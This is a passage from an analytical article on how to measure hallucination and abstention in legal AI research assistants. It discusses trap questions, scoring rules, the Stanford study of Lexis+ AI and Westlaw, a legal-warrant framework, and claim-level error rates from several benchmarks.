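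The simplest solution for a test is to use false premises that the documents contradict. *NeoQA* (2025), which generates questions about fictional news events, allows only one false premise per question and requires it to be incompatible with the evidence. The right reply is then a correction, which the evaluator can check against a specific passage.

### Checking the traps

A trap is valid only if the collection does not contain the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7% were answerable. At that error rate, an assistant that behaved perfectly would appear to fail seven traps in every hundred. UAEval4RAG looks for the answer in the six passages that best match the question, but if the assistant's search misses the answer, the same search may miss it during the check. For a legal collection, the evaluator should run several kinds of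 search, using the wording of the answer as well as the question, and have a lawyer read the results. Thakur and colleagues manually reviewed every trap after their automatic check.

The evaluator also has to find out whether the model can answer from memory. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, used Peng and colleagues' method to generate out-of-database questions for two large collections. Systems running GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 26%, 33% and 39% of them correctly. If the systems were told to use only the documents, these correct answers broke that rule, but they were not invented.

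To check for memory, an evaluator can put each trap to the model without any documents and set aside those it answers correctly. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tests memory more directly by asking models to recite Taiwanese statutes, mark any wording they are unsure of, and say so if they do not remember the provision. The GDPR is a poor source of traps because models have seen it so often. Fictional documents avoid this problem, and a convenient one for legal tests is a contract that the evaluator drafts for the test and never publishes.

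A trap's wording can also reveal that it is a trap. If traps mention "new" rules or recent dates and ordinary questions do not, a model can learn to abstain whenever those words appear. Thakur and colleagues excluded such words. They then removed the names of things in the game and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by phrasing alone. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so the phrasing left little for a model to exploit.

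Finally, each trap needs an answerable question of the same form. The question about deceased customers could be paired with one about living customers, with everything else unchanged. Without such controls, a model can score well by abstaining often, even if it can't tell which questions have answers. On SQuAD 2.0, a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions had no answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model that runs on users' devices abstained on 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises and invented answers to the rest. The model also refused 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. If it had refused a third of those too, the 30.9% would have shown only that it refuses about a third of all questions.

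### Sorting and counting the replies

Franzone and colleagues label each reply as attempted, abstained or unusable, the last being for empty or garbled text. Four judge models agreed on these labels 99.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for how well the passages supported an answer. Judging whether an assistant answered is much easier than judging whether it had grounds to. But a legal test needs finer classes, as four possible replies to the question about the September code show:

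| Class | Reply |
|---|---|
| Abstention | "I found no breach-reporting code in the documents, so I cannot give the deadline." |
| Premise denial | "There is no breach-reporting code, so no supplementary report is due." |
| Invented answer | "The supplementary report is due within 30 days." |
| Partial answer with a warning | "I found no such code, but the deadline is probably 72 hours, as in Article 33." |

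The last class is hard to score. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats a reply that declines and then guesses as partial abstention. The warning has some value, but the lawyer still receives a deadline that no document supports. A warning is the right response when the documents answer only part of the question. If a lawyer asks for both the reporting deadline and the fine for missing it, an assistant without Article 83 should give the 72-hour deadline and add that it cannot find the fine. Evaluators should therefore record whether the documents support the answer that accompanies the warning.

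Suppose an evaluator asks an assistant T trap questions and Q answerable questions. On the trap questions, the assistant abstains a times, denies the premise d times and invents an answer without a warning v times. On the answerable questions, it abstains f times.

- Correct-abstention rate = a / T
- Premise-denial rate = d / T
- Invented-answer rate = v / T
- False-abstention rate = f / Q

The correct-abstention and invented-answer rates can add up to less than 100%, because some replies deny the question's premise, guess with a warning, or are unusable. Questions whose premise the documents contradict need a separate count, in which a correction supported by the documents is a success.

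Evaluators often merge some of these classes. The judge prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts pointing out problems in the user's question as a form of abstention. Peng and colleagues count a corrected premise as "unanswered", and the forms of abstention that Wen and colleagues list include disputing the question and answering cautiously with a disclaimer. Two imaginary assistants, each facing 100 traps about rules that are real but missing from the collection, show what this does to a score:

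| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 50 | 60 |
| Premise denials | 25 | 5 |
| Invented answers | 15 | 30 |
| Partial answers with a warning | 10 | 5 |
| **Correct-abstention rate** | 50% | 60% |
| **Rate if premise denials also count** | 75% | 65% |
| **Rate if warned guesses count as well** | 85% | 70% |

On the same replies, B scores better under the strict rule and A scores better under both lenient ones. Thakur and colleagues also scored their results under strict and lenient rules, and some of their conclusions about which models abstain well changed with the rule. The strict rule is the right one for these traps because 25 of A's replies wrongly state that a binding rule does not exist. Such a reply could do more harm than an invented deadline, because a lawyer who believes there is a deadline will probably look it up.

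The false-abstention rate helps distinguish a good assistant from one that is merely cautious. An assistant that abstains at random, with the same probability on every question, will on average have equal correct-abstention and false-abstention rates. Subtracting the false-abstention rate from the correct-abstention rate therefore gives an average of zero for random abstention, zero for an assistant that always abstains, and 100 points for a perfect one.

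Franzone and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation if every answerable question the models left unattempted counts as a false abstention. With random passages around the evidence, the models abstained on 95% of the traps and left 21.5% of the answerable questions unattempted, a difference of 73.5 points. With passages from a keyword search, the figures were 74% and 25%, and the difference fell to 49 points. Passages close to the subject led the models to answer more of the traps and attempt slightly fewer of the answerable questions.

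## The third view: a supported claim can still be bad law

Counting unsupported claims and setting trap questions both compare an assistant's answers with its documents, so neither test shows whether the documents state the law that applies. Legal collections contain repealed statutes, rules from other countries, and judgments that a higher court later reversed. Even a judgment that still stands includes statements without legal force, such as the losing side's arguments and dissenting judges' opinions. An assistant that presents a dissent as the law is wrong, but its claim still counts as supported because it matches a retrieved chunk.

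Magesh and colleagues found a mistake of this kind while testing Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from LexisNexis. They asked what standard US courts apply to abortion restrictions. The assistant named the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. But *Reynolds* was describing the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer who checked the answer against *Reynolds* would have found the same outdated standard there.

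People who hold the third view therefore test answers against the law itself and want each cited source to be one a lawyer could properly rely on. A claim is misgrounded if its cited source does not support it or does not apply to the question. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, argues that misgrounding may be worse than inventing a case, because the cited source looks authoritative.

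### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. The products have changed since then, so the rates are out of date, but the scoring rules remain useful. The researchers publicly registered the study's 202 questions on 22 March 2024. With one exception, they had not yet tried any of them on the tools, so they could not select questions they had already seen the tools fail.

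| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can private parties sue under a certain section of the Voting Rights Act in one group of states? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian steals by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

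The researchers pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without a search tool.

Human coders first marked each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made a response incorrect, even if it was irrelevant to the question. They then coded the groundedness of the correct responses. A response was grounded if its key claims cited applicable sources that supported them, ungrounded if key claims had no citation, and misgrounded if a citation did not support its claim or did not apply. The two codes produced three outcomes:

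- Accurate: correct and grounded.
- Incomplete: a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.
- Hallucinated: incorrect, or correct but misgrounded.

Computer scientists usually use "grounded" to mean faithful to the retrieved documents, but Magesh and colleagues deliberately use it differently. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model reports that case faithfully, they count the citation as misgrounded, because they are testing the search and the model together.

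| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column shows hallucinated responses as a share of accurate and hallucinated responses combined. Ask Practical Law AI has a higher share than Lexis+ AI. Their headline rates look equal mainly because Ask Practical Law AI answered much less often. GPT-4 hallucinated more than any of the three products.

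Westlaw's rate partly reflects the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

To check the coding, a fourth person who had seen only the written rules coded 48 responses again. This person agreed with the original coders on 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

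κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported kappa was 0.77, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about 37% of the responses by chance. Seven disagreements in 48 responses could shift a tool's rate by several percentage points, but they probably don't explain the gap between 17% and 33%.

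The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination, and a response could have more than one. Inapplicable authority, the cause most relevant to the third view, contributed to 38% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of Westlaw's. That is roughly 6% to 8% of all responses from each tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. In several of these, the tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided, an error that a careful comparison with the source would reveal. So probably only a minority of the mistakes needed a test against the law to catch them, but that is still too many for a tool that lawyers rely on.

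Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so a test that checks only citations could miss the mistake. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the lawyer got the claim without the citation that would have warned them.

The study scored questions with false premises differently. The ideal reply corrected the premise and cited a case, but "I cannot find any information on this topic" also counted as correct. A stock refusal such as "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" did not. The distinction makes sense because the first reply reports the result of a search, which a lawyer can use. But the scoring also rewards a tool that finds nothing because its search is poor. Replies that denied the premise, such as by saying that no such case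 existed, also counted as correct. Accuracy was highest on these questions, but there were only 22 of them, including ten deliberately absurd ones, such as one about the theft of sunlight. Tests from 2026 give better evidence on how current models handle false premises.

### Objections from the vendors

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research assistant. Critics called this an unfair comparison with Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters said that Practical Law was not designed for research into cases and statutes. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw the question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, and it corrected the premise. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests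 for access to Westlaw. The critics' objection was fair, but when the company then provided access, Westlaw's assistant hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what a hallucination is and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says the company promises only that its linked citations are free of hallucinations, not that its answers are perfect. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They are right that an existing link proves very little, but their definition is strict in ways a lawyer might not expect. Ten questions asked for a case citation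 in the standard American format, and a response with a missing court or a wrong year counted as incorrect and therefore as a hallucination.

Pfeifer also pointed out that the tests came before an upgrade to Lexis+ AI in late April 2024. The researchers accept that their results do not cover the newer version.

Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters after the Stanford researchers added Westlaw to their study. He reported about 90% accuracy in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. Outsiders cannot check this because only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard questions on purpose and did not try to estimate how often the tools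 hallucinate in ordinary use.

Dahn's 90% and the study's 42% do not necessarily conflict, because the questions differed and the grading rules may have differed too. His reply does not include the questions or the rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap they explain. The study does show that searching real legal documents had not eliminated hallucinations, contrary to the marketing claim it set out to test. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting a law firm's own error rate.

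### Legal warrant

The Stanford codes apply to whole responses. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose judging each claim. They define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a such as a statute or judgment, and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. An authority warrants a claim in a given context if it meets five conditions:

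- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in that context.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the assistant gives it.

Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An assistant answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If the opponent had been a private company, which changes only k, the same answer and citation would have been right. Someone who asks on day 40 and gets this answer might give up an appeal that is still open.

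A strict support test might catch this error, since the 30-day rule itself refers to the exception. It would be less likely to catch the *Casey* error, because the text of an overruled judgment does not record that a later court overruled it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight types of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Existence | The source or quotation does not exist. |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim. |
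| Authority status | The assistant presents a dissent or a commentary as binding law. |
| Jurisdiction | The rule comes from the wrong court or legal system. |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete, overruled or not yet in force. |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case or who has to prove what. |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a false assumption in the question. |
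| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority is missing or conflicting, or key facts are unknown. |

Counting unsupported claims already detects attribution errors, and trap questions detect many cases where a system accepts a false premise or overreaches. The third view mainly adds checks on authority status, jurisdiction, timing and procedural posture.

The support labels also go beyond entailed, contradicted and neutral. Direct support means that the source states the claim and the facts meet its conditions. Inferential support allows a legal inference from a definition, exception or cross-reference. Partial support means that the source supports only a narrower claim or one of several conditions. Other labels are equivalent to contradicted and neutral. "Out of scope" is for a source that does not legally apply, however clearly it states the rule, such as a Californian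 trial order offered as binding in a Canadian housing dispute. "Unsettled" is for questions on which valid sources conflict or none controls.

Only consequential claims count, meaning those that could plausibly change what the user does or how the user sees the legal risk. Each gets a weight w(c) for the harm an error could do, and the weighted error rate is

Σ w(c) over the claims that are unsupported, overbroad or out of scope / Σ w(c) over all claims.

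Suppose an answer has ten consequential claims and only the deadline is wrong. The unweighted rate is 10%. If the deadline has a weight of five and each other claim has a weight of one, the weighted rate is 5/14, or 36%. Weighting fixes a weakness of simple counts, which treat all errors as equally serious, but the result depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

A separate score measures whether the assistant chose the right response, which may be to answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct the question or abstain. In the appeal example, a reply that only recommends a lawyer makes no false claim but still fails, because the assistant could have explained both deadlines.

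Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six prompts, including the appeal against the agency, the same appeal against a private company, and a question about whether *Casey* still applies. For each prompt they wrote three answers themselves: one that states the usual rule, one that refuses, and one that gives only what the law supports. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All 18 passed on whether their sources were real and relevant. Thirteen passed on warrant and seven on how they responded to the user, according to the labels published for each answer.

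Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers to show particular failures, so, as they acknowledge, the pilot cannot show how often real assistants fail. It does show that people can apply the labels and that a real, relevant citation is not enough. It is less convincing on whether warrant adds anything to a strict support test. The five answers that failed on warrant were the same five that lacked full support at sentence level, so a test that rejects partial support would have failed the same answers. The exception might be the answer about *Casey*. Taranukhin and Shwartz knew that the case was no longer good law, but a judge model given only the old judgment would probably have passed the claim. They say that their argument would be weaker if warrant scores on real outputs rarely changed the verdict.

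### Naming an authority without relying on it

Even a well-chosen citation does not show that the model used the authority to reach its conclusion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested this in *Cited but Not Consulted* (October 2026), using seven models whose weights anyone can download, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the facts of a case the same, changed the authority in the question, and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, a model might have to decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

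When instructed to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. Their verdicts changed less often, in 30% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court and in 43.3% to 50% of cases about confidentiality agreements. In a fourth test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the answer changed in at most 21.7% of cases.

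These figures overstate the problem. Two authorities can lead to the same verdict, so a model that applies both correctly often has no reason to change its answer. The "Doe v. Roe" result is weak evidence for a similar reason. If the surrounding text already explains the point of law, a good lawyer would also give the same answer after the case name changed.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked only at cases where the correct verdicts differed. A model that applied both authorities correctly would have changed its verdict every time. The five models tested did so in only 21% to 53% of the human rights cases. This is the best evidence in the paper, but ordinary legal mistakes could also produce such low rates. Changing the article also changes the question, and two of the five models changed their human rights verdicts more often when the researchers substituted a meaningless placeholder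 than a real article. Each model saw only about 30 cases per comparison, and none of them searched for documents, so the rates may not carry over to commercial assistants.

The finding leaves warrant intact as a test of a finished answer. If Article 8 supports the conclusion, a lawyer can rely on Article 8 however the model got there. But the finding weakens the inference that an assistant that cites the right authority now will reach the right result later, when the authority is different.

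### The cost of checking the law

Testing answers against the law takes much more expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours of expert work for a first set of 250 prompts, plus the time to prepare the sources and instructions. Each new system then produces new claims to label. Software could suggest labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz want a legally trained person to confirm the labels on high-risk claims. Magesh and colleagues did all their scoring by hand.

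Lawyers also disagree about the law, which makes some claims hard to label. Taranukhin and Shwartz would mark these claims as unsettled and penalise an assistant that presents one side as settled, but experts first have to agree on what is unsettled. Lexis+ AI said that one federal appeals court had not decided what employees must prove about the cause of retaliation after family or medical leave. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because they considered a recent decision of that court controlling, and the conflicting cases were older lower-court decisions. A coder without this legal knowledge could easily have accepted the answer.

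Finally, the correct answer can change after the test. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under restraining orders for domestic violence could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. The researchers marked this as a hallucination because the appeals court there had struck down the federal ban on possession in *United States v. Rahimi*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 21 June 2024, less than three weeks after the date on the updated preprint. Someone grading the same answer under the law in force that July would have marked it correct. Every test item therefore needs a date, a jurisdiction and a saved copy of the sources as they stood on that date.

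A firm that cannot do this for every claim can limit it to claims where an error would do the most harm, such as those about deadlines and eligibility rules. Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise recommend starting with a narrow subject, such as federal appeal deadlines, where a lawyer can check the governing rules quickly.

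## Is an unsupported claim an invented one?

Some of an assistant's unsupported claims may be true statements from the model's memory, and others may only introduce the topic or sum up. If 20% of its claims are unsupported, it may therefore have invented less than a fifth of what it wrote. People who count claims disagree about how many of the unsupported ones are invented. Three papers from 2026 allow a rough estimate for legal assistants.

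### Sorting the claims by hand

In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 532 questions about Canadian case law. Real legal queries are private, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from court decisions. Law students and a paralegal then looked up relevant cases and edited AI drafts into reference answers.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small ones that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Each answered the questions with the search limited to the cases the experts had chosen, and again with the search covering the whole collection of 1,117 documents. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the documents.

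| Unsupported claims | Experts' cases only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 25.1% | 29.0% |

At least 20% of claims were unsupported in every set-up. Limiting the search to the experts' cases lowered the rate by only two to five points, so failure to find the right cases explains little of it.

Zhao and colleagues then read 25 unsupported claims from the best-supported model in each condition. For Gemma, which worked from the experts' cases, they classed about 42% as valid context or conclusions and 58% as real errors. For Gemini, which searched the whole collection, they classed 60% as valid and 40% as errors.

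Most of the valid unsupported claims came from the required answer format. The prompt told the models to open by paraphrasing the question and to conclude by drawing the evidence together. One answer began by stating that the inquiry concerned a part-time employee who had left after a cut in hours. No court decision supports that sentence, because it describes the question. With a different answer format, the same models would probably have had a lower unsupported-claim rate.

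The real errors would matter to a lawyer. One answer presented a minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as binding law. Another applied the test for litigation privilege, which protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, to the separate privilege between solicitor and client. A third described a duty that applied only "if requested" as unconditional.

Few of these errors are inventions in the ordinary sense, since most distort something in the documents. In each sample, two of the errors were correct facts that the model attributed to the wrong source. Two of Gemini's ten errors were uses of outside knowledge, although the prompt allowed "very general legal knowledge". In one, a document said that an estate's executor or administrator could sue on the estate's behalf, and the model added that nobody else could. A lawyer might well accept that inference. If these two claims are not counted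 as errors, Gemini's share of real errors falls from 40% to 32%.

### How 25 claims became a range of 8% to 29%

Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of all claims are hallucinations. For the lower figure, they multiply the share of real errors in a sample by an unsupported-claim rate. The result of 8% appears to combine Gemini's 40% with Gemma's 20%. Using each model's own figures gives somewhat higher estimates:

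| | Unsupported | Real errors in the sample | Estimated share of all claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, experts' cases | 20.2% | 58% | 11.6% | 8% to 15% |
| Gemini, whole collection | 23.4% | 40% | 9.4% | 5% to 14% |

The intervals are wide because 25 claims is a small sample. If Gemini's sample had contained three more errors, its estimate would have risen from 9.4% to 12.2%. The intervals also account only for chance in sampling, not for disagreement about what counts as a real error or for errors among the claims that the judge model passed, which the researchers did not sort.

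The upper figure of 29% is Qwen's entire unsupported-claim rate when it searched the whole collection. It would be correct only if every unsupported claim were a hallucination, which is very unlikely given the other two samples. If the share of hallucinations among Qwen's unsupported claims were the same as Gemma's or Gemini's, its hallucination rate would be between 12% and 17%.

The share of claims that the retrieved documents do not support is 20% to 29%, not the 8% to 29% given in the paper's abstract. Quoting the abstract's range would understate the low end of the unsupported-claim rate.

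### Eight systems on two European laws

Das and colleagues compared claims with reference answers instead of sorting them by hand. Their dataset, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 149 English questions about the GDPR and 168 French ones about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and one legal expert checked them.

The eight systems combine two search methods with four writing models. The search methods are keyword matching and an embedding model called E5. The writing models are Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mixtral, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each system retrieved ten chunks per question.

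The same researchers analysed the answers again in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*. The table combines results from both papers. "Unsupported" means that no retrieved chunk entails the claim. "In neither" means that the reference answer does not entail it either. "Answers", a measure added in the second paper, is the share of answers with at least one "in neither" claim.

| Search and model | GDPR: unsupported | GDPR: in neither | GDPR: answers | Civil code: unsupported | Civil code: in neither | Civil code: answers |
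|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3 | 6.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 23.8% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Keyword, Mixtral | 6.8% | 3.4% | 20.1% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 7.6% | 2.9% | 30.9% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5, Llama 3 | 15.9% | 9.5% | 48.3% | 14.7% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5, Mixtral | 8.1% | 4.7% | 21.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
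| E5, GPT-4 | 10.9% | 3.0% | 20.1% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 14.2% | 5.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. With keyword search on the GDPR, GPT-4 has a higher rate of unsupported claims than Llama 3, 7.6% against 6.7%. But well over half of GPT-4's unsupported claims match the reference answer, compared with under a third of Llama 3's. If we count only unsupported claims that are also absent from the reference answer, GPT-4 does better, with 2.9% against 4.6%.

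Llama 3 is again narrowly ahead on the share of answers affected. It made 67 of these claims in 44 answers, and GPT-4 made 63 in 46 answers. GPT-4's claim-level rate is lower mainly because its answers contain more claims in total. The gaps of 0.9 and 1.4 points that favour Llama 3 are small enough to be chance, so neither is a good reason for a buyer to choose one model over the other.

Das and colleagues report a faithfulness of 90.9% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, which would mean that 9.1% of its claims were unsupported. This is probably a misprint for 96.9%, because the two kinds of unsupported claim add up to only 3.1% and the system's other scores also imply 96.9%. With the published figure, GPT-5 would rank last instead of first among the four models with keyword search.

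A more serious problem is that Llama 3 and Mixtral apparently received worse chunks than GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the keyword searches of the civil code, so the gap between 45.8% and 8.3% of answers does not come from the models alone. The retrieved chunks contained about 65% of the reference answers' claims when Llama 3 or Mixtral generated the answers, but more than 90% when GPT-4 or GPT-5 did. The search runs before the model generates anything, so this figure should be almost the same for all four. With E5, the chunks contained about 80% of the claims for every model, so the comparison is fairer.

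GPT-5 made more unsupported claims when embedding search gave it less of the information it needed. On the GDPR, the chunks retrieved by E5 contained only about 65% of the reference answers' claims, against 82% to 86% with keyword search. GPT-5's correct claims from memory rose from 1.6% to 8.6%, and its claims found in neither text rose from 1.5% to 5.6%. Most of the additional unsupported claims were correct, but errors also increased.

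To check whether the results held elsewhere, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. The researchers conclude that the main trends reappeared. Llama 3 did remain the weakest model overall, but the best system changed. GPT-5 with keyword search had bad claims in 33.8% of its answers on the civil code, up from 8.3% in the earlier test. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rates, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. A firm should therefore be wary of choosing a system based on its score on questions that another language model wrote.

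### Missing from the reference answer

It is also risky to call a claim incorrect because the reference answer does not contain it. Across the eight systems, Das and colleagues found that only 44% to 70% of claims matched the reference answers. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, nearly half of all claims were absent from the reference answer although a relevant chunk of the regulation entailed them. Few of those claims can misstate the GDPR, and most are details that a shorter reference answer left out.

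The Canadian study supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues also examined 25 of Qwen's claims that the experts' answers did not contain. Twenty were too detailed or irrelevant, and only two were hallucinations.

The "in neither" columns therefore probably include some true claims from memory that the reference answer omitted. There may also be a bias in GPT-4's favour, because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and its additions are more likely to match them than another model's equally correct additions.

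### Which text did the judge use?

The claim-level rates in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* equal the narrower "in neither" figures for all eight systems on both laws, although the paper's definition seems to cover every unsupported claim. Under the definition as written, GPT-5 with E5 would have a rate of 14.2% on the GDPR instead of the reported 5.6%.

The strict rate counts only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the ordinary rate. Yet on the civil code it is higher for five of the eight systems. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the strict rate is 6.1% and the ordinary rate is 1.2%.

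A likely explanation is that the two rates check claims against different texts. Suppose a chunk states a general rule and the reference answer gives an exception. A claim that repeats the general rule is supported by the chunk, so the ordinary rate does not count it. If the strict rate compares claims with the reference answer alone, it counts the same claim as a contradiction. The paper does not say that the rates use different texts. Separate runs of the judge model could also have produced conflicting labels.

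The distinction affects one of the paper's conclusions. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the ordinary rate is 5.6% and the strict rate is 1.5%. The researchers infer that most of the model's hallucinated claims are unsupported but not contradicted, which follows only if both rates come from the same labels. An evaluator who publishes either rate should state whether the judge saw the chunks, the reference answer or both.

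### Single errors and clusters

Most of the faulty answers contain only one claim found in neither text. Adding up the counts in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* for all systems and both laws gives 654 faulty answers, of which 397 (61%) have exactly one such claim. The share varies by system. On the civil code with keyword search, it was 23 of 26 for GPT-4 and 33 of 77 for Llama 3. The most in a single answer was nine, from GPT-5 with E5.

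These data also allow a wider test of the independence formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the claim-level rate and n is the number of claims per answer. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, the formula predicts 24% from the published rate of 1.5%, which is closer to the observed 20.1% than the 29% predicted from the pooled rate. For Llama 3 with E5, p is 9.5% and n averages 9.2, so the formula predicts 60%, compared with an observed 48.3%.

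The formula predicts too many faulty answers in 15 of the 16 combinations of system and law. The exception is GPT-4 with E5 on the GDPR, where the formula predicts 19% and the observed share was 20.1%. The largest error is for Mixtral with keyword search on the civil code, where the formula predicts 68% and the observed share was 41.1%.

Allowing for differences in answer length lowers the prediction for Llama 3 with E5 on the GDPR only from 60% to about 56%, so clustered errors probably explain most of the gap in this case. The formula therefore gives a rough and usually pessimistic estimate of how many answers need correcting when a vendor publishes only a claim-level rate.

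### True claims without a source

Whether a correct claim from memory should count against an assistant depends partly on what the test is for. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such a claim should not count. They define a hallucination as a factual error, and they criticise several datasets, including RAGTruth and FaithDial, for confusing support with truth by marking true statements as hallucinations.

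Their alternative estimates the probability that a claim is true by considering both possible origins:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

Suppose a claim about a fine has a 30% chance of being supported by the chunks. It is 95% likely to be true if supported and 60% likely if not. Its overall probability of being true is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 71%, even though a support test would probably reject it. To estimate how likely an unsupported claim in a long answer is to be true, Fadeeva and colleagues remove the chunks from the prompt and calculate the probability the model assigns to the same words.

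They tested this on long answers that four small models gave to general-knowledge questions. For all four models, the combined estimate found false claims better than a support score alone. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, the best result of any method was 0.173, so neither approach is close to replacing a human check. They also excluded claims they could not verify as true or false. Such claims are common in law, where sources may conflict or leave a question open.

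The opposing argument is that a reader cannot tell a correctly recalled claim from a false one, so a lawyer has to look up an uncited €10 million fine either way. The correct claims may also make the reader more willing to trust the false ones.

The results from Das and colleagues show how unreliable memory can be as a source. On the GDPR, 31% to 72% of unsupported claims matched the reference answer, depending on the system. On Luxembourg's civil code, the range was 19% to 45%, and all eight systems did worse than on the GDPR. The models have probably seen far more text about the GDPR, although the difference in language and the completeness of the reference answers may also contribute. A firm that tests an assistant on well-known legislation could conclude that claims from memory are mostly harmless, then use it on obscure law where they are mostly wrong.

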